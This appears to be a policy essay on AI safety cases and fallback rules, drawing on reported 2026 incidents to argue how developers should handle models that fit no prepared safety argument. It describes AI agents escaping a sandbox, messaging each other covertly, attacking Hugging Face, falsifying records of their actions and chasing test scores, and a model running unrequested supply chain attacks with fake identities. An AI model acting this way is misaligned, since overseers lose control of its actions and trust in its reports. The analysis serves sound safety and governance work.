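The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which an AI developer's protections faced a situation the developer had not expected. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of comparable scale that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the protections it uses in its products to see what the models could do without them.

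The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. From 8 July, they left each other messages and reached the internet through a shared service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

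Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine and gave much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

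A safety case for running this test would have needed at least four assumptions:

- The agents can't communicate with one another.
- The sandbox keeps them off the internet.
- An agent that can't do its task will stop or ask for help.
- If any of this is wrong, staff will find out in time to prevent harm.

All four turned out to be false. Because isolation failed, the agents were more capable as well as harder to contain. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would get information for the others. Testing agents one at a time would have underestimated what the group could do, however well the testers elicited each agent's abilities.

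OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents chained together several previously unknown flaws to get around it. This part of the argument was partly circular, because OpenAI couldn't tell whether the sandbox was strong enough without knowing how good the models were at exploiting flaws, and it was using the sandbox to find that out. Every developer that tests cyber ability has this problem. Developers can reduce the danger by building containment for a considerably stronger model than they expect, but they have to guess how much stronger.

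The third assumption failed because many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had found a way to generate the expected answers, but they believed the scoring software would also check whether they had obtained the answers honestly. OpenAI's version didn't check this. Many agents therefore kept up the attack for days with no chance of improving their scores.

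OpenAI considers the search for solutions online a primary cause of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different precautions. Removing answers from the internet would not stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to find out how to get credit for it.

The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents successfully falsified something, always on a small scale. These cases are direct evidence that cyber skill can damage the records on which other safety arguments rely.

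Finally, OpenAI wasn't monitoring models' reasoning during these evaluations, although it did so for many training runs and most internal coding work. An alert on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face had ended.

OpenAI already had hacking on its list of dangerous abilities, but the way the agents combined their work and behaved during the incident was surprising. Their behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that giving the models ChatGPT's production instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Behaviour also varied between agents, and some read the message board and declined to take part. A more detailed capability profile would not have predicted any of this.

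A template written only for release would not have helped either, because nobody planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI's view that capable agents can also cause harm when they exceed their authority in "an internal research or privileged-access setting". Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has since said it will revise its Preparedness Framework to take more account of the environments in which models operate.

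### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI published a more controlled test of unrequested behaviour on 28 September 2026. It gave OpenAI's models a security exercise in a simulated environment and recorded whether they carried out a supply chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

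Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, and it used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

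The figures partly reflect skill, since an attempt counts only if the model is able to complete the attack. GPT-5.5 might have scored zero because it was better behaved or because it was less capable. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation, and AISI concluded only that it was "possible" that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

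But OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. Both findings could be right, in which case a developer couldn't deal with behaviour by adding "alignment" to the template as a fifth domain with three levels, because Astra would rank above Sol in one setting and below it in another. The template would have to say which settings matter for each argument, and the developer would need test results from those settings.

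Some of the information that AISI found valuable in deciding what to test came from earlier incidents. AISI also said that a full assessment would have to find failures that no previous model had shown, and called this an "urgent and open technical question". Until someone answers it, a template's tests of behaviour will mostly cover failures that have already occurred.

### Branches based on assumptions

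A defender of templates can accept all of this and still argue that the branches should be defined by what each safety argument assumes, rather than by everything a model might be able to do. The developer would list those assumptions in advance and check after training whether they hold. A new ability would matter only if it made one of them false. The braking controller's supplier did much the same in its safety manual.

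For a test like ExploitGym, such a template might look like this:

| What still holds | Argument the developer could use |
|---|---|
| The sandbox would hold against the model's best efforts | The model can't reach anything it could harm |
| The sandbox might fail, but monitoring and shutdown are fast and reliable | Staff or software will stop an escape before it causes harm |
| Neither is reliable, but the model stays within its instructions even when it is stuck | The model won't try to escape |
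| None of these | None |

This is the strongest argument for prepared branches. A model with an ability nobody had imagined would still fall into one of the four rows. The list of assumptions is also much easier to review than a list of abilities, because it concerns the developer's own systems and reasoning. A reviewer can go through each step of the argument and ask what must be true for it to work.

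The method would have helped in July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which happened to clear the board, and restarted the tests. If the argument for testing had included a written condition that it would end when agents communicated with each other, either of the first two observations would have ended it more than a week before the break-in. A written list would also have made it obvious that the argument relied on monitors that nobody had switched on.

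The sandbox is a worse case for the defender, because OpenAI had checked it and a reviewer would probably have marked that assumption as satisfied. The list could also have made the protections look more independent than they were, since the agents used the same shared service to communicate and to reach the internet. Suppose a reviewer gives isolation and internet blocking each a 1 in 20 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 400, but if a fault in one service defeats both, the chance could be as high as 1 in 20. OpenAI's technical report now recommends using several independent controls for each security objective and treating none as fully robust. It also recommends having the company's own AI agents attack its systems continuously, because a series of small, unrelated changes can open a gap in a system that was secure when last checked.

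Probably no one would have written down the assumption that agents stop when a task is impossible. AISI's incident with Mythos 5, in the same month, began similarly. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had mistakenly set up tasks with no apparent solution, and that it hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people. AISI explained that it had not been clear that "such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training". Two organisations with extensive experience testing models had therefore relied on much the same unstated assumption. They and everyone else can now add it to their lists, but it was missing when the two organisations first needed it.

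AISI's results for Astra make it hard to rely on the third row of the table, so the developer would have to use containment or monitoring. The ability that makes these safeguards necessary could also weaken them. AISI agrees that both may be needed but warns that they could become less reliable as models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to oversee.

Experts can also badly misjudge how long a barrier will last. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

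The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no security staff or AI system responding to attacks, that one important Windows protection was off, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These caveats make the result less alarming for real companies, but they are less reassuring about AISI's forecast, because the network's builders missed the configuration error and a sandbox can contain the same kind of mistake.

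Assumption-based branches therefore cover more surprises than branches based on a list of abilities, provided that the written assumptions are the right ones and people can check them against a model that may be better at finding flaws than they are. A model that defeats its sandbox, evades its monitors and ignores its instructions belongs in the last row of the table. Although the selection rule will have classified it correctly, the developer will have no safety argument to complete.

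## What to do when a trained model fits no prepared argument

A developer whose trained model fits no prepared argument has to use the template's fallback rule. This will usually delay a finished product, so the developer and reviewer should distinguish this situation from more common problems that have easier remedies.

### When the fallback rule applies

Suppose two teams test Heron on the 40 short tasks, and it solves 7 for one team and 10 for the other. The developer doesn't know whether it belongs in the low or the medium branch. More testing may settle this. Until then, the developer can use the medium branch because it is stricter.

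Now suppose Heron solves 31 tasks. The medium branch clearly applies, but the red team gets past Heron's refusals in an afternoon. The developer has the right argument but can't complete it yet. It has to repair the safeguards and let the red team try again. The template already states what the safeguards must achieve.

A model fits no prepared argument when no branch could be completed even with more tests or better versions of the planned safeguards. Sometimes the model meets no branch's entry conditions, as with the version of Heron that solved 6 tasks while hiding its abilities. In other cases the selection rule picks a branch, but the argument in that branch doesn't cover the danger. For example, an argument about each copy of a model separately would not have covered the agents that worked together to attack Hugging Face.

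When the selection rule picks a branch that doesn't address the model's actual danger, the error is harder to notice than a gap in the entry conditions, where the rule picks no branch at all. The fallback rule should therefore also apply when the developer or reviewer describes in writing, with some evidence, a route to severe harm that the selected branch doesn't address. Evidence is required because otherwise an overly cautious reviewer could stop every release.

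### What existing commitments require

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and to continue developing or deploying a model only if the company judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. If no protections could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

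Read strictly, the commitments require a developer without a safety argument to stop, because it can't make that assessment. But they don't specify how good the assessment must be. Each company also writes its own thresholds, so the commitments require no action on a danger for which it hasn't written one.

The EU Code goes further by allowing signatories to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise they must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment. These rules cover any systemic risk the developer identifies, including risks outside the four the Code names. The Code therefore gives developers a default action, but they decide when the risk has become acceptable and may take as long as they like.

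Company frameworks such as OpenAI's and Google's mostly tie their duties to listed levels of ability, and Anthropic has dropped its general pledge to pause. Duties tied to levels can deal with a model that reaches a known level before its safeguards are ready, but they are much less helpful when a model poses a danger for which no level is listed.

### Six possible fallback rules

| Rule | What it assumes | What it costs | When it fails |
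|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the strictest branch | Protections for the worst expected model also cover this one | Expensive safeguards and more interruptions to legitimate work | The model is beyond the highest prepared level, or dangerous in a different way |
| Hold the model | It can do little harm while the developer keeps it | Lost sales, idle staff and delayed benefits | It is dangerous inside the company, or nobody knows what would end the hold |
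| Limit its users or uses | The developer can tell which ones are safe | Less than a full hold | Access spreads, or the model causes harm without a malicious user |
| Write a new case | A sound argument exists and reviewers have time to check it | Weeks or months of work | The writers begin with the launch date and work backwards |
| Retrain the model | The developer knows what caused the problem | Computing power and another round of tests | Training hides the behaviour without removing it |
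| Rewrite the template | The template was at fault | Delay now, but less trouble with the next model | The developer rewrites it to let the present model through |

Applying the strictest branch doesn't establish that a model is safe if its capabilities exceed the highest prepared level. Suppose Heron's reviewers designed the high branch's containment tests for a model that completes about 10 of the 20 break-ins, and Heron completes all 20 in an hour. The reviewers could still apply that branch, but they would have no reason to think that the containment would hold. OpenAI has a similar problem because GPT-6 Astra and the stronger GPT-6 Cyber are both at Critical, the top level of its framework.

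A hold has to specify which activities stop, because delaying a release doesn't prevent a model from causing harm during testing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided job by job what could resume. The company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". A hold can also stop the work needed to lift it, so OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new, more secure environments first.

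Limiting access is often a reasonable compromise. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI returned a model to limited internal use under new controls after a pause. The model reportedly tried to log in to other running machines and issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to terminate on one of them, but the command timed out. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since the model's return. But the reported behaviour did not require a malicious user, so choosing trustworthy users would not have been enough without the new controls.

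A developer writing a new case can trace which claims relied on the failed assumption, as car engineers do under ISO 26262, and keep the rest. This can still be slow, since the outside review of DeepMind's scheming argument took three months. Retraining may be quicker, but the developer then has to apply the selection rule again to the new model.

The developer can combine these rules by holding a model under the strictest available protections from the first day and treating limited access, a new safety case or retraining as possible ways to end the hold. A rewritten template should apply only to later models.

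### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI repeatedly stopped or held back work on its models between July and September 2026. These decisions show what a developer does when it lacks a complete safety argument, although not all of them concerned a model that fitted no prepared argument.

| Decision | Rule that existed beforehand | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some frontier training after the Hugging Face incident | No public rule for this situation | Training resumed after OpenAI hardened its systems and expanded monitoring |
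| Pause of Astra jobs below stricter security standards, from 7 August | Safeguards required during development at Critical | Jobs resumed as they met the standards, and Astra's release followed in September |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | No public rule for this run | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| Pause of training and tool use for the most capable models, after 20 September | A rule for pausing an activity after an unresolved alert | Training resumed on 1 October |
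| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | An internal alignment standard for releases | OpenAI did not release the model and planned to reuse its base |

The Astra pause is the clearest case of a prepared rule working. OpenAI announced the pause the day after concluding that the model might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

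But OpenAI was still defining and building those safeguards while the work was stopped. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the framework's High level, and it was also unclear here. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. That is better than a pause that ends on a fixed date whether or not the safeguards work, but it would be more reassuring if OpenAI had set the requirements before it had a model that needed to meet them.

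### Rewriting the framework with Astra in development

On 18 August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." A company would put that advice into practice with a fallback rule.

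Two weeks later, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release under the existing framework. It had responded to the problems it found by adding monitoring and security measures beyond what the framework spelled out. But outsiders couldn't check Astra against the stricter standard, because no version of it had been published. By 18 November, when OpenAI described its new safety reviews, it didn't appear to have published a rewritten framework.

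The evidence for releasing Astra also shows how a developer can focus too narrowly on preventing the previous failure. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI reported the simulated supply chain attacks in which Astra did far worse than Sol. Both tests were artificial and neither used the full production safeguards. Still, OpenAI's result supports a claim about only one kind of misconduct, and ending a hold requires evidence about other kinds too.

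### How the September pause ended

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If this alert had the highest priority, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's August rules by about two hours, so agreeing on a rule in advance did not ensure that they followed it.

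OpenAI then went beyond the affected run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of its own agents attack the research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training after 11 days.

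OpenAI concluded that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a much weaker claim than saying the agents couldn't get out. The standard may be sensible, since monitoring is supposed to catch what a sandbox lets through. But if OpenAI chose it after seeing the results, it could have picked whatever standard its systems met.

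The conclusion also depends on whether the monitors work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

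OpenAI turned some of this improvisation into a lasting rule. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it said that red-teaming with large amounts of computing power was now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed. But its ban on live internet access during training will last only until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company didn't describe those safeguards.

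### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard that applied to it, so its case is closer to the Heron whose refusals didn't work than to a model that fits no prepared argument. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on authority and honesty (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

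OpenAI chose to both hold and retrain the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the company planned to investigate the cause of the decline while it continued to refine the underlying model. That cause may be hard to separate from a change OpenAI wanted. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task, and a model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also exceed its authority. Jain called this a trade-off. Retraining the model to ask permission more often could bring the laziness back.

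News of the decision came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, when the company had strong reason to want a new product. This is good evidence that a large developer will sometimes give up a launch over alignment results. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. According to thezvi, Altman called the decision part of the "normal course", since the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is a worse product as well as a less safe one. The decision is therefore weak evidence about what a company would do with a model that its customers love but that harms other people.

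### The pressure to find a convenient branch

A developer can avoid a hold by deciding that its model fits a branch after all. It might relabel the new ability as a mild form of a listed one, or pass it to the product team as an ordinary complaint. It might also pick whichever defensible way of scoring a test gives the most convenient result. METR's three estimates for Sol show how much the scoring method can change the result. This can happen without anyone lying, because a team that has worked on a model for a year will find the reassuring interpretation easier to believe.

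Competition makes this worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a clause in the 2025 framework that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model. It also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, though the company's head of preparedness said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". InfoCom reports that OpenAI later described its training pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

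thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra by holding back its own next top models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. That would reduce the penalty for caution, but only while the leading company was willing to give up part of its lead. Anthropic did delay pretraining new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch, as InfoCom reports, that the decision had nothing to do with any safety incidents.

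A template can't remove these pressures, but it can make giving in to them more visible. If declaring that a model fits no branch leads to an open-ended halt, staff will avoid declaring it. A limited hold with known conditions for ending it is easier to start.

### What a usable rule would name

The developer and reviewer should settle four things before training:

- **The default action.** The developer doesn't release the model or give it new access. It may run the model only to study or repair it, under the strictest protections available.
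- **Who decides.** Either the developer's safety lead or the outside reviewer can start the hold, but both must agree to end it.
- **The evidence that ends it.** Within ten working days, they write down a claim about the new danger, a test of that claim and a pass mark. They do this before anyone runs the test.
- **The time limit.** After 60 days, they must end the hold on that evidence, restrict the model to a use they can defend, abandon it, or publish their reasons for an extension.

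The hold must never end automatically when the time limit expires, or the developer could just wait it out. The limit is meant to force a recorded decision, so that a hold can't lapse unnoticed or block a harmless product indefinitely.

Giving the outside reviewer a veto would be the largest change from current practice. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) shows that Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and oversight trust, while Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. According to an OpenAI update (2025), a board committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". That power is useful, but the committee's members all belong to the organisation that loses money when a release is delayed. An outside reviewer paid by the developer has a different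 conflict of interest, because they may want to be hired again.

### A model that passes every test

Suppose the same developer trains a second model, Plover, and reuses Heron's template with branches added for the other three dangers in the EU Code. Plover solves 3 short tasks, completes no break-ins and shows no sign of evasion. It shows equally little capability in biology, manipulation and loss of control, so every result puts it in a low branch.

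During a spare week, a tester pastes in an unsigned comment and Plover names the colleague who wrote it. In further tests, Plover picks the right author from 100,000 candidates 60 per cent of the time, given 500 words of anonymous writing. The best existing tool is right 5 per cent of the time. A government that gave Plover 10,000 anonymous posts could identify about 6,000 critics, and might arrest up to 4,000 people whom Plover had wrongly named.

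Applying the strictest branch would achieve very little, because protections against hacking don't stop anyone from asking Plover who wrote a comment. Holding Plover back from release works well, since it does little harm on the developer's own servers. Restricting it to historians who study dead authors might be defensible, but account checks would have to stop them from pasting in text by living ones. Retraining Plover to remove its skill at identifying authors is doubtful, because that skill may come from the same sensitivity to style that makes it a good writer.

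Under the proposed rule, the tester's report lets the safety lead start the hold. The developer and reviewer write a new claim, that Plover with safeguards is hardly more useful for unmasking people than existing tools, and set a pass mark of 8 per cent for red-teamers' success rate. The developer trains Plover to refuse requests to unmask people. On day 40, red-teamers still succeed 35 per cent of the time by asking it to rank writing samples by similarity. The developer adds a classifier that detects this method, and by day 58 the rate is down to 7 per cent, so the hold can end.

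The developer might object that Plover never needed a hold. OpenAI's revised 2025 framework tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Unmasking critics easily meets most of these conditions, but the framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Whether Plover would cause harm on that scale depends on who used it. The Seoul commitments would require nothing unless the developer had set a relevant threshold. The EU Code is stricter because developers must also consider large-scale risks to fundamental rights.

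Heron's original top claim would not have helped either, because it concerned attacks on hospitals, power grids and water supplies, and it is true of Plover. The fallback rule therefore has to refer to severe harm in general, and the reviewers have to decide beforehand whether that includes harm to people's freedom. They should also reserve testing time for abilities that aren't on any list. If the tester had spent that spare week on something else, the developer would have released Plover with a complete safety argument and no reason to doubt it.
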